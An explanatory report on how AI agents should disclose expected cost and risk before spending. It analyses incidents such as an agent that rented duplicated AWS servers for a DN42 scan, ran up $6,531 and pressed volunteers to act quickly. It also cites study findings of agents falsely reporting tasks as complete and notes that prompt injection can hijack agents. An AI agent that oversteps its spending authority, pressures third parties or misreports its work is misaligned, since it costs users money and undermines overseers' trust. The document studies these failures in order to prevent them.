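# Telling Users the Expected Cost and Risk Before an AI Agent Spends Money, Compute or Other People's Time

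## What agents spend, and what can be disclosed beforehand

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps, with some freedom to choose those steps. Its tools may include a web browser, a payment card or access to a cloud computing account, so it can run up costs while it works. The user, the person or organisation the agent acts for, bears those costs. A pre-action disclosure is a statement of expected cost, risk and alternatives that the user receives before the agent commits resources.

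### The DN42 case

DN42 is a practice network that hobbyists run on their own small servers, using the routing technology of the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026, an account named JertLinc3522 opened a request, written by an AI agent, in the project's code repository. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the text. The agent's user wanted it to register with DN42, connect fully and index the network. The agent's instructions barred it from writing code in repositories, so it asked an administrator to do the registration. It gave a deadline of the following week, when its key to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, would expire.

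The volunteers pointed the agent to the registration guide, closed the request and told it to ask its owner for permission to write the code itself. The agent then opened a pull request, presumably with that permission. A pull request is a proposed change to shared files that a maintainer must accept.

According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent also rented five large AWS servers, each with 48 virtual processors and 22.5 gigabits per second of bandwidth, plus supporting services. It ordered them through a template, a file that lists what AWS should create, and applied the template repeatedly, duplicating the whole set. The user noticed about a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS later cut the bill to $1,894. The community estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have handled the work.

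Five servers do not explain a bill of that size. Spread over five machines and 24 hours, $6,531.30 is about $54 per machine per hour, and a server of this class rents for a few dollars an hour. Most of the money must have gone on the duplicates, the supporting services and network traffic. An honest forecast of the agent's plan, made just before launch, would therefore probably have been a few hundred dollars a day, far below the final bill but perhaps still enough to stop a hobby project.

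Lan Tian, who took part in DN42, saw the public side of the affair but not the conversation between the user and the agent, so it is unclear from Lan Tian's account what the user knew about the cost. The user had handed over the AWS key and set the deadline, but seemed surprised after stopping the agent, writing that "the cost too high and much charges on card". *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post that quotes Lan Tian's account at length, includes that message and an earlier one in which the agent told the volunteers that its machines were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". The agent was warning people who were not paying, to get them to approve the connection quickly.

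The commitment point is the last moment when a cost can still be avoided without loss. Here it fell just before the agent first applied the template, and nothing required the agent to go ahead then. The pull request was still waiting when the user stopped the agent (the same message asks the volunteers to accept it), so the servers had been idling for a connection that nobody had granted. The agent could have waited for the volunteers' answer before renting anything, at no cost.

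After the launch, the loss grew by the hour, whereas the full price of a non-refundable plane ticket is lost at once. Each further hour was a smaller commitment that the user could still have refused, but only if they knew about the previous one, and the bill is slow to show that. InfoQ notes that AWS logs the launch of a machine within minutes, while the cost can take up to 24 hours to appear in the billing data.

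### Money, compute and other people's time

The agent in the DN42 case used money, compute and the time of people who had never agreed to deal with it. Compute can count toward either of two budgets. The internal budget is the cost of the agent's own computation, mostly from using the language model. The external budget is what the agent's actions commit in the world, such as money, stock or time. The AWS servers belong to the external budget even though they are computers, because the agent rented them as a means to an end. Writing its messages used the internal budget.

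A user needs separate figures for the computation an agent uses and the money it commits, since either can be large while the other is trivial. An agent that books a flight may use a few cents of computation to commit a thousand dollars. *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) describes the reverse, an Amazon job for Anthropic's language model Claude that cost $1.8 million, overshot its budget by 860% and failed. That implies a budget of roughly $190,000. Nobody noticed for nearly five months, according to *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026). Inexperience with usage charges is unlikely to explain the lapse, since Amazon sells cloud computing and tools for monitoring its cost.

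Third-party time is the time of people outside the agreement between user and agent who must deal with what the agent does. It does not appear on any invoice. In the chat logs that Lan Tian published, eight DN42 participants discussed the agent within about four and a half hours of its first request, before the argument over its scanning plans was fully under way. They did not object to scanning itself. *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42* (2026), a bilingual copy of the post, says that people who plan a scan on the network usually announce it on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate. DN42 therefore already had a form of disclosure to third parties, which requires one email.

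The volunteers spent some of their time on revenge, which complicates the accounting. Once they judged the agent's intent to be malicious, they set about wasting its computation and AWS resources and, according to Lan Tian, took some enjoyment in it. This probably raised the bill, though it is unclear by how much, and a forecast based on server prices would not have included it. On 10 May, an email in the user's name asked the same volunteers for donations to cover the $6,531.30, and they refused.

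### How usage charges build up

Providers of language models commonly charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and they count both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. An agent uses far more tokens than its visible output suggests, because at each step the model typically rereads the record of the task so far. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second, and a total of 2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 over *n* steps. It therefore reads 420,000 tokens over twenty steps and 1.64 million over forty, nearly four times as many. Discounts for repeated text reduce the effect on cost, but a task that takes twice the expected number of steps can still cost well over twice the expected amount.

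When an agent uses a paid tool, each call adds to the cost of the task. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial company had set an agent to reconcile its ledger. The agent met a corrupted value, its formatting tool failed, and it kept trying to force a correction. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls, costing about $50,000 in total. Each call cost a little over $3 on average, which few people would question if they saw only one.

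Rented machines and some ready-made agents are billed by time instead. Gandha and Mishra explain in *Setting up real time budget alerts for AWS DevOps Agent usage* that AWS charges $0.0083 per second for its DevOps Agent, which investigates faults in computer systems. That is $0.498 a minute, or just under $30 an hour. The unit price is fixed and public, but the length of the job is unknown.

An agent's own progress reports are not a safe guide to what it has spent. *Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents under friendly and hostile conditions. The documented failures include uncontrolled resource consumption and several cases in which an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted the report. Figures for money already spent should therefore come from the provider's meter where possible.

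### Estimate, quote, cap, confirmation and bill

A user might see five things about cost that are easy to confuse. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a website is slow. The agent charges the DevOps Agent's rate of $0.498 a minute, and the other figures in this example are invented. Most such jobs take between 20 and 60 minutes, but this one takes 74.

| Form | What the user reads | What the user pays |
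|---|---|---|
| Estimate | "Probably $10 to $30. About four jobs in five fall in this range." | $36.85 |
| Fixed quote | "$25 for the whole investigation." | $25 |
| Cap | "Work stops at $30 unless you approve more." | $30 for an unfinished job, or $36.85 after a second approval |
| Confirmation prompt | "Start the investigation? Yes / No" | $36.85 |
| Bill after the fact | "You owe $36.85." | $36.85 |

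An estimate is a forecast that may be wrong. Here the user pays $6.85 more than the upper figure, and this excess is called the overrun. A fixed quote is a promise to charge the stated price, so the seller would absorb the extra $11.85 and presumably charges enough on short jobs to make up for it. A cap is a spending limit that the agent cannot exceed without new approval. A confirmation prompt is a request for consent, and a bill is a statement of what the user owes after it is too late to decline. One task can involve several of these. When an agent buys a train ticket, the listed price serves as a quote, while the cost of the agent's search is an estimate.

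Figures that look like a bill can also be estimates. In July 2026, a pricing error in AWS's cost tool inflated customers' estimated charges. *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* (Dina, 2026) reports that one customer who had used $0.19 of services got an estimate of $2.5 billion. An agent that passed on such a number without checking it would not have told its user anything useful about the cost.

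A spending cap limits the damage if it acts in time, which budget controls running on day-old billing data may not, but it is a poor guide to what will happen. A $30 cap fits both a job that will almost certainly cost $4 and one that will almost certainly hit the limit and stop with nothing to show. It would be sensible to approve the first and refuse the second, but the user cannot tell them apart from the cap. With a cap of $1,000, the DN42 user would have saved more than $5,000 of the original charge but still paid $1,000 for work that a $5 server could have done. After stopping the agent, the user proposed a smaller one with a restricted AWS key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second. Those measures limit access and speed, but the user could not have worked out the price of the second attempt from them.

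A bare "confirm?" is even weaker, because it records the user's agreement without giving them any basis for it. The DN42 agent needed explicit permission to write code in a repository, an act that cost almost nothing. If it had also needed permission to rent servers, a user who did not know what five such machines cost, let alone several copies of them, might well have said yes to a prompt reading "Create the scanning infrastructure?"

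### The parts of a full disclosure

A disclosure that lets the user decide has four parts. The DN42 agent could have supplied most of them on 9 May.

- A cost range, meaning an estimate with a lower and an upper figure and a stated chance that the true cost falls between them. It should cover the internal and external budgets and say whose time the action will take. However rough such forecasts are, they need not wait for the bill. The security company Trend Micro's *Trend Vision One deployment costs* prices a setup built from the same kind of AWS template that the DN42 agent used. In one part of that setup, the storage costs of malware scanning come to $238.94 a month for 1,000 servers and $716.81 for 3,000. The figures come with their assumptions, down to the operating system and the number of files.

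- The main risks, including the chance that the money buys nothing. The agent first proposed to scan an address block that holds 2^120 addresses, about 10^36. By one volunteer's rough calculation, a single standard subnet of that block would have taken on the order of a thousand years at the full speed of all five servers. A scan of the whole block was certain to fail at any price, which a user would want to know before hearing what the servers cost.

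- Cheaper alternatives, including doing less. The $5 server was one. A volunteer in the chat also wondered whether existing routing records and registry tools already held what the agent was after. Another doubted that the records were open to the public, but asking would have cost nothing.

- What happens on an overrun: whether the agent stops, asks again or carries on, and what the user will have to show for the money at that point. The trigger need not be a sum of money. "Stop if more than five servers are running" would have caught the duplicated template within minutes, from the launch log, long before the charge reached the card.

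## Deciding when to stop and ask

Reading a disclosure takes time, and an agent that produced one before every action would use up much of the time it was supposed to save. Whether a question is worth asking depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the user would choose something else if they knew the expected cost, the risks and the alternatives. Let *L* be the average loss from not asking in those cases, and let *c* be what the user loses by being interrupted.

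### The threshold rule

If the agent goes ahead without asking, the user loses *L* in a fraction *p* of cases and nothing in the others, so the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If the agent asks, the user loses *c* every time but then gets what they would have chosen. The agent should therefore ask when *p* × *L* exceeds *c*.

Suppose an interruption takes 20 seconds and the user values their time at $30 an hour, which makes *c* about $0.17. The other figures in the table are illustrative.

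| Action | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One $4 call to a paid database | 2% | $4 | $0.08 | Proceed |
| The same call, triggering a $30 overdraft fee | 2% | $34 | $0.68 | Ask |
| $600 hotel booking, easy to cancel | 2% | $5 | $0.10 | Proceed |
| $600 hotel booking, non-refundable | 2% | $600 | $12 | Ask |
| $900 computing job | 15% | $500 | $75 | Ask |

For the computing job, *L* is $500 rather than $900 because a user who objected might still have paid $400 for a smaller version.

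The agent has to guess *p*, and it may be too confident in a plan it has just drawn up, but a rough guess is often good enough. With $500 at stake, the agent should ask unless the chance of an objection is below about 1 in 3,000, and it can rarely be that sure of what someone wants. If *p* is between 1% and 20%, the agent should always ask when *L* is above $17 and never when it is below $0.85. It needs a good estimate of *p* only when *L* is between those figures.

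Twenty seconds is optimistic because it assumes the user is available and can easily return to what they were doing. If the interruption takes ten minutes of their time, *c* is $5, and the range in which *p* matters is $25 to $500. The $900 job still passes the test by a factor of 15. When the user is asleep, *c* also includes the cost of the delay, such as an overnight fare increase. An agent can reduce *c* by combining questions into one message and working on other parts of the task while it waits.

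*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, covers software in which either the user or the program can take the next step, and explains how the program can decide whether to act, ask or do nothing. His example was LookOut, a program that read messages in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Horvitz put a value on each outcome (acting or not acting, when the user did or did not want help) and derived two thresholds for that estimate. LookOut did nothing if the estimate was below the lower threshold, started scheduling if it was above the upper one, and asked whether the user wanted help if it was in between.

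In the notation used here, the upper threshold is a confidence of 1 − *c*/*L*. The agent needs to be about 96% sure before it makes the $4 call without asking, and 99.97% sure when a mistake would cost $500. The lower threshold also applies to spending. If one user in 500 would want an optional extra, the agent should usually drop the idea without mentioning it.

### Refunds, tight budgets and small sums that add up

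Irreversibility raises *L*, as the two hotel bookings show, but a right to cancel helps only users who know about the booking before the deadline. If one dissatisfied user in ten missed the deadline, the average loss on the cancellable booking would rise from $5 to about $65. Since 2% of that is $1.29, the agent should ask after all. An agent that books first because it can cancel later therefore needs to report the booking and the deadline immediately.

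*L* also depends on the user's finances. The overdraft fee in the table raises it, but even without a fee, losing $4 may hurt one user as much as losing $10 hurts another. For the first user, *L* is $10, so the expected loss on the database call is $0.20 and the agent should ask. Agents usually know little about their users' finances, so it makes sense to let users set a lower threshold once, at the start, without explaining why.

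The rule can fail badly when the agent applies it to one action at a time. Suppose a task needs 300 of the $4 calls. The expected loss on each is $0.08, so the agent never asks, and the user gets a bill for $1,200. The total expected loss is $24, far more than the $0.17 of the user's time that a question takes. It is probably even higher, since someone who would accept a $4 charge without thinking might well refuse $1,200. If the agent knows roughly how many calls it will need, it should ask once about the whole batch, because asking about each call would take $50 of the user's time to prevent an expected loss of $24.

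Often the agent does not know the number in advance, as with the agent that kept trying to correct a corrupted ledger entry. Runs like that need a cumulative threshold, an amount of spending since the last approval that triggers a new question. A simple model gives an idea of the right size. Let *S* be the threshold and *h* the chance, per dollar spent, that the run turns into something the user would stop. Questions then cost *c*/*S* per dollar of spending. A run that goes wrong does so, on average, halfway between two questions and wastes about *S*/2, which adds *h* × *S*/2 per dollar. The total is smallest when

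*S* = √(2*c*/*h*).

If an interruption costs $5 and the agent takes one bad turn per $1,000 spent, *S* is $100. The threshold depends on the square root of *h*, so a fourfold error in estimating *h* changes it only twofold. A $100 threshold would have stopped the ledger agent after about 30 calls at just over $3 each, or less than ten seconds at its average pace.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has written a version of this trade-off into its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, an agent may act only within a scope of autonomy, meaning limits that it and the user both understand. The scope should settle which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must pause for approval. Spending time or money counts as a side effect, and OpenAI's examples include buying tickets, delegating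 to other agents and generating tokens.

OpenAI suggests storing the scope as a record called ScopeOfAutonomy, with fields for the permitted tools, a latest time and a maximum cost (max_cost). Software outside the model can then compare max_cost with the running total and stop the work, which it couldn't do if the limit existed only in the conversation. The agent must also hold any sub-agents (agents it delegates work to) to the same scope. For money, that only works if they draw on one shared total, because five sub-agents with separate $4,000 limits can spend $20,000.

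The $4,000 figure comes from OpenAI's example of a business trip. A user asks for flights from San Francisco to London, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport, and tells the assistant to go ahead and book everything. In OpenAI's recommended reply, the assistant still stops once before booking to state its assumptions, such as non-stop flights and a three-night stay, and to propose a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline for finishing. The threshold rule calls for this stop because the user never mentioned a price and an unwanted itinerary could cost hundreds of dollars.

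The reply is weaker as a disclosure. It includes a $4,000 cap but no cost estimate, and it omits how much a one-stop flight would save. One line with a cost range and the price of the one-stop flight would have fixed both problems.

OpenAI wants agents to keep strictly to the agreed scope, even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. If a $4,150 itinerary would spare the traveller a night in an airport, the agent still has to ask before booking it. OpenAI also counts acquiring resources among the high-risk activities that need explicit authorisation. Under that rule, the DN42 agent would arguably have needed permission to rent servers, even though it held a working AWS key. But OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that users must repeatedly confirm trivial actions, because users could get into the habit of confirming everything.

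OpenAI's guidance also covers cases where *p* is likely to be high. The model should lean towards asking before a potentially costly action if an instruction seems to conflict with what the user wants, if the user may have made a mistake, or if it is unclear where the instruction came from. For ordinary details, it should assume that the user wants what a reasonable person would want and avoid trivial questions. It can also lower *L* without asking, by choosing reversible steps or doing a dry run. In one example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the assistant proposes archiving them instead.

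OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec's guidance on side effects as a rubric for grey areas, a list of considerations that the model should balance against finishing the task quickly and well. A rubric is reasonable for a model in the middle of a task, because the model will rarely have good figures for *p* and *L*. The threshold rule is probably more useful to the developers who choose the defaults. They can use it to notice, for instance, that an agent is asking about $4 calls while starting $900 jobs unasked. OpenAI also acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

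### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI has since revised the document more than once. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update on 18 August 2026 that mostly concerned other matters but added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. A larger revision on 29 October 2026 reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

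In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found that the section on side effects had moved from root level to user level. Users and developers can now override it by explicit instruction, which nobody outside OpenAI could do before. Mowshowitz regrets the change but relays an assessment from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do.

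That is probably right for users, since they could always agree to a wider scope. It may matter more for developers. A shopping app that earns a commission on each sale has a reason to tell the model to give less weight to expense, and the 2025 ban on upselling mentioned only revenue for language model providers.

According to Mowshowitz, one rule that stayed at root level requires the model to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. An agent that mistook a live checkout page for a test could spend real money without asking.

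The new text also comes close to the definition of *p* given above. Under it, the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and according to Mowshowitz, it should check when it thinks the user might not endorse the request on reflection. But OpenAI adds that the model must not treat a predicted decision as one the user has already made.

A fair objection to the threshold rule is that an agent that proceeds at *p* = 2% is acting on a prediction of consent. The best answer is that the rule applies only within a scope the user has agreed to. The user decides whether the agent may spend money on a task, and the agent uses the threshold to decide which details to ask about. An agent with no authority to spend should not buy something merely because the user would probably like it.

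### Anthropic's guidance for Claude

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude addresses the same trade-off. Waiting for a human can cause long delays on long autonomous tasks, so Claude should look for ways to avoid them, such as asking a question while it keeps working, or making its choices clear and easy to reverse. Anthropic asks for special caution before potentially destructive actions. In line with the threshold rule, it considers the commitment point, just before such an action, the time when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

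Anthropic, however, does not prescribe anything like the max_cost field, which reflects the contrast Mowshowitz draws between OpenAI's reliance on rules and the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Software can check a number in a record more easily than it can check whether a model used good judgement about money. "Destructive" is also an awkward word for overspending, since renting five idle servers destroys nothing. A capable model could probably generalise from deleted files to wasted dollars, but mentioning cost explicitly would be safer.

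### Tests of whether agents ask

Published tests show that developers can train agents to stop before a purchase. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could operate websites through a browser. The safety report for that release, *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), explains that OpenAI trained the agent to ask for confirmation before finalising actions that affect the outside world, such as making a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI mainly measured recall, the share of relevant actions for which the agent asked first.

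| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (earlier product) |
|---|---|---|
| All relevant actions | 91.0% | 90.8% with GPT-4o, 92.1% with o3 |
| Completing financial transactions | 100.0% | No figure |
| Editing permissions | 100.0% | No figure |
| Sending high-stakes communications | 99.9% | No figure |

OpenAI calls the 91.0% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the evaluation. The 100.0% for financial transactions is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't say how many cases it tested. If there were no failures in 50 cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, compared with about 0.06% if there were none in 5,000.

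Recall also doesn't penalize unnecessary questions. An agent that stopped before every click would score 100%, so a good test would count those questions too. The score doesn't depend on whether the user saw a total, a refund policy or a cheaper option. A test built around completing transactions may also miss metered spending, where no checkout page marks the moment of commitment.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse transfers between financial accounts and similar high-stakes tasks instead of asking the user first. The agent refused in 89.0% of tests, compared with 98% for the o3 version of Operator. OpenAI also added a watch mode that paused the agent on sensitive sites, such as online banking, whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation.

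All these results are for models several generations old. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) still has sections on user confirmations during computer use and on accidental destruction of data. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. That improvement probably carries over to spending to some extent, but a model could become much more careful with files and still be careless with a cloud account.

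### Approval fatigue

The threshold rule assumes that the user reads each question and answers it well. But users who get many similar requests tend to stop paying attention to them, which is called approval fatigue. If the user catches only a fraction *q* of the actions they would object to, asking is worthwhile when *q* × *p* × *L* exceeds *c*. For the $900 job, asking is still worthwhile even if *q* is 1%, though the user would then miss 99% of the actions they would object to.

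The best-known recent approval rate comes from coding agents, which typically ask before running a command or changing a file. When Anthropic introduced an automatic approval mode for its coding agent Claude Code in March 2026, it reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't by itself show fatigue, because attentive users would also approve most prompts from an agent that mostly proposes sensible actions. If the other 7% were genuine objections, *p* was at least 7% for those prompts, and a $0.17 question would be worth asking whenever a mistake cost more than about $2.40. Few of those prompts were about money, so the figure is only a rough guide to purchases.

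In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. So many experienced users were still paying attention, but had switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. This works for code, because users can usually restore an earlier version, but it works badly for a non-refundable ticket, which the agent can buy before the user has time to step in.

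Older fields have measured the problem on a larger scale. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts in prescribing software. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million browser security warnings. Users clicked through 70% of warnings about a site's encryption in Chrome but only 33% in Firefox. One difference they pointed to was that Firefox could remember an exception the user had already made, while Chrome showed the same warning again. Many overrides were probably correct, as with the coding prompts, but the gap between the browsers suggests that design and repetition matter a lot.

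Frequent questions tire users, so the cost of asking one includes its effect on how carefully they read later ones. Suppose many small prompts lower the chance that the user properly reads the prompt for the $900 job from 90% to 60%. The expected loss on that job rises by 30% of $75, or $22.50, which is about the value of the time the user would spend on 130 interruptions. For an agent that asks often, fatigue could easily matter more than the 20 seconds each interruption takes.

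### Confirm every purchase, set a cap, or judge each case

OpenAI takes the strict approach with its newest payment product, a wallet for agents that requires a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the payment with a biometric check such as a face or fingerprint scan (*Mga note ng pag-release*, 2026, a Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes).

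The main advantage of a face scan outside the model's control is that it does not rely on the agent's judgement. An attacker can take control of an agent by hiding instructions in a web page (prompt injection), and a hijacked agent will not report that its user would object. In OpenAI's 2025 tests of the visual browser, ChatGPT agent disregarded such instructions in 95% of a set of difficult cases. Even when an agent follows them, the scan protects users who look at the total.

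For occasional shopping, this approach takes little time. Twenty purchases a month at 20 seconds each add up to less than seven minutes. It works much less well for metered services, as with the 300 database calls, and it defeats the purpose of an agent that works overnight.

A user can instead set a cap and tell the agent never to ask, and some payment protocols let the user sign such a limit in advance. This fits the threshold rule when totals are small, since few questions about a $10 budget are worth asking. But a higher cap lets the agent waste more money without breaking any rule. With a $4,000 cap, it could book a $3,900 itinerary when an equally good one costs $2,900.

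Judging each case lets the user concentrate on the expensive ones, but a person or a program has to do the judging. OpenAI's dots, which *Introducing dots* presents as always-on agents, combine several methods. The user defines what a dot may do on its own, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules that the user can set and a separate check before a dot acts. A separate check makes sense because an agent is poorly placed to find fault with its own plan, but such checks also make mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, the automatic reviewer behind Claude Code's approval mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

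A miss rate of 17% is acceptable for $4 calls but much too high for $900 jobs, so it makes sense to combine the three approaches. The agent, or a separate checker, can decide alone about small, reversible spending. A fixed rule should make the agent ask before spending more than a modest sum, perhaps $25, before any non-refundable spending, and whenever spending since the last approval passes the cumulative threshold. An overall cap should apply in case the other controls fail. Similarly, US rules on recurring debits let consumers choose to be notified only when a payment falls outside an agreed range. OpenAI's dots also combine approaches. They use case-by-case judgement for most actions but, because they pay through ChatGPT Wallet, need confirmation for every purchase.

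The developer can adjust the fixed spending limit based on users' answers. If users decline one in five purchases just above a $25 limit, the limit is probably too high, because they would have declined many of the purchases just below it too. If they decline one in a thousand, it may be too low. But users who have stopped reading the prompt also rarely decline, so before raising the limit, the developer should check how long people look at it.

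## Forecasting the cost range and the chance of failure

To apply the threshold rule, an agent has to estimate what an action will cost. It can look up the price of a hotel room, but the cost of its own computation depends on how many steps the task takes and how much it reads along the way, which it finds out only by doing the work. The work may also fail, so a user deciding whether to approve a job needs a cost range and a separate estimate of the chance of failure.

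### Why the cost of computation is hard to foresee

*How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) compares the record an agent rereads at every step to a growing snowball. Providers cache, or store, text the model has already processed and charge much less when the model reads it again.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's prices for GPT-5 as $1.25 per million tokens of new input, $0.125 for cached input and $10 for output. In the earlier example, the record grows by 2,000 tokens a step. If the model writes 300 tokens at each step, 20 steps cost about $0.16 and 40 steps about $0.42. Doubling the steps multiplies the cost by 2.6, and input accounts for 71% of the cost of the 40 steps.

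The number of tokens a task uses also depends on when the agent adds material to its record. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) builds a forecasting system on the fact that if one stretch of work adds *g* tokens to the record and *n* model calls follow, those calls read an extra *n* × *g* tokens. An agent that opens a 30,000-token log file at step 5 of 40 adds 1.05 million tokens of later reading, compared with 150,000 if it opens the file at step 35. Before it starts, the agent doesn't know whether or when it will need the file.

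Input makes up nearly all the tokens in coding work, but its share of the bill depends on prices and caching. In a case study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bai and colleagues found that rereading cached text was the largest expense in every phase. By contrast, Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, found that output from Kimi K3 was 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, because 96.3% of the input came from the cache at a discount. A forecast in dollars therefore needs separate counts for new input, cached input and output.

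### What eight models spent on 500 coding tasks

Bai and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how much these costs vary. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, with tests that check each fix. Eight models (Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2) attempted every task four times, for about 16,000 runs in all. On average, a task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code.

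When the same model repeated the same task, its most expensive run cost about twice as much as its cheapest on average, and in extreme cases one run used up to 30 times as many tokens as another. The twofold figure probably understates the spread, because it is based on four runs per task, which rarely include the extremes. Even someone who understood the task perfectly would therefore struggle to predict its cost as a single figure.

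Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run of a task to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. The models also tended to use more tokens, and so cost users more, on the 100 tasks that all eight failed than on the 230 that all eight solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about 2 million for Kimi K2.

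Human judgement of difficulty only weakly predicts how many tokens an agent will use. Software engineers estimated how long a professional would take to fix each bug, and the rank correlation between their estimates and token use (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1) was 0.32. When two tasks had different ratings, the one rated harder used more tokens roughly two times in three. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

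On the same tasks, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5.

### Agents' forecasts of their own costs

An agent can inspect a job before starting and forecast its token use, but the forecasts tested by Bai and colleagues accounted for at most about 15% of the variation in actual use. Each model explored the code and ran existing tests, then estimated how many tokens it would use, without fixing anything. The highest correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. For input tokens, the highest was 0.38, for Kimi K2.

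All eight models underestimated token use, especially for input. The prompt included a worked example totaling about 1.27 million tokens, which might have anchored the estimates. Removing it made the underestimates worse and lowered the correlations to between 0.12 and 0.21 in the two models that could still follow the instructions without it.

The forecast itself costs money. GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% of the task's cost on forecasting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 32%, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 each spent more than twice the task's cost. At that last rate, the forecast for a $6 job would cost more than $12, so an agent that forecasts by exploring needs a small budget for the forecast.

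Ouyang and colleagues tested later models. They compared each agent's forecast with the median of past runs, which ignores the task at hand, and with TokenCast, a statistical model trained on past runs that makes a forecast in about two milliseconds. The table gives the average error, in thousands of tokens, of forecasts made before each run on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Agent's own forecast | Median of past runs | TokenCast |
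|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 152.0 | 179.0 | 144.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 138.9 | 171.0 | 150.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 163.6 | 193.0 | 157.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 194.5 | 232.0 | 212.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 221.0 | 284.0 | 192.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 264.8 | 302.0 | 272.3 |

Every agent's forecasts beat the median by 12% to 22%, so inspecting the task gives the agent some useful information, but the errors are still large. GPT-5.4's median run used between 245,000 and 315,000 tokens, depending on the software around the model, and its forecast was typically off by about half that many tokens.

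The agents did much worse at judging their own uncertainty. When they gave ranges meant to contain the true cost 90% of the time, the ranges did so in only 52.7% of cases. TokenCast, which widens its ranges using runs set aside for that purpose, reached 82.0% with ranges about twice as wide. It therefore makes sense to let the agent help estimate the central figure but to set the width of the range from records of past runs.

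The newest models may instead overestimate, at least when forecasting time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed separate runs. Sol's forecast was too high on 83% of tasks, Astra's on 66% and Fable's on 63%. All three had a median forecast of 15 minutes, but Sol's median run took 6. At the $0.498 a minute that AWS charges for its DevOps Agent, 15 minutes would cost $7.47 and 6 minutes $2.99. An overestimate of that size could make a user turn down a worthwhile job. It is unclear whether newer models would also overestimate tokens.

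### The planning fallacy and reference class forecasting

People underestimate what their own projects will take, much as the agents in Bai and colleagues' tests did. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979). They argued that planners focus on the particular steps and obstacles of the current project and neglect how similar projects turned out.

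Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross measured how much psychology students underestimated the time they needed to finish their theses in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). The students expected to take 34 days on average and took 56. Even their average forecast for everything going as badly as it possibly could was too short, at 49 days.

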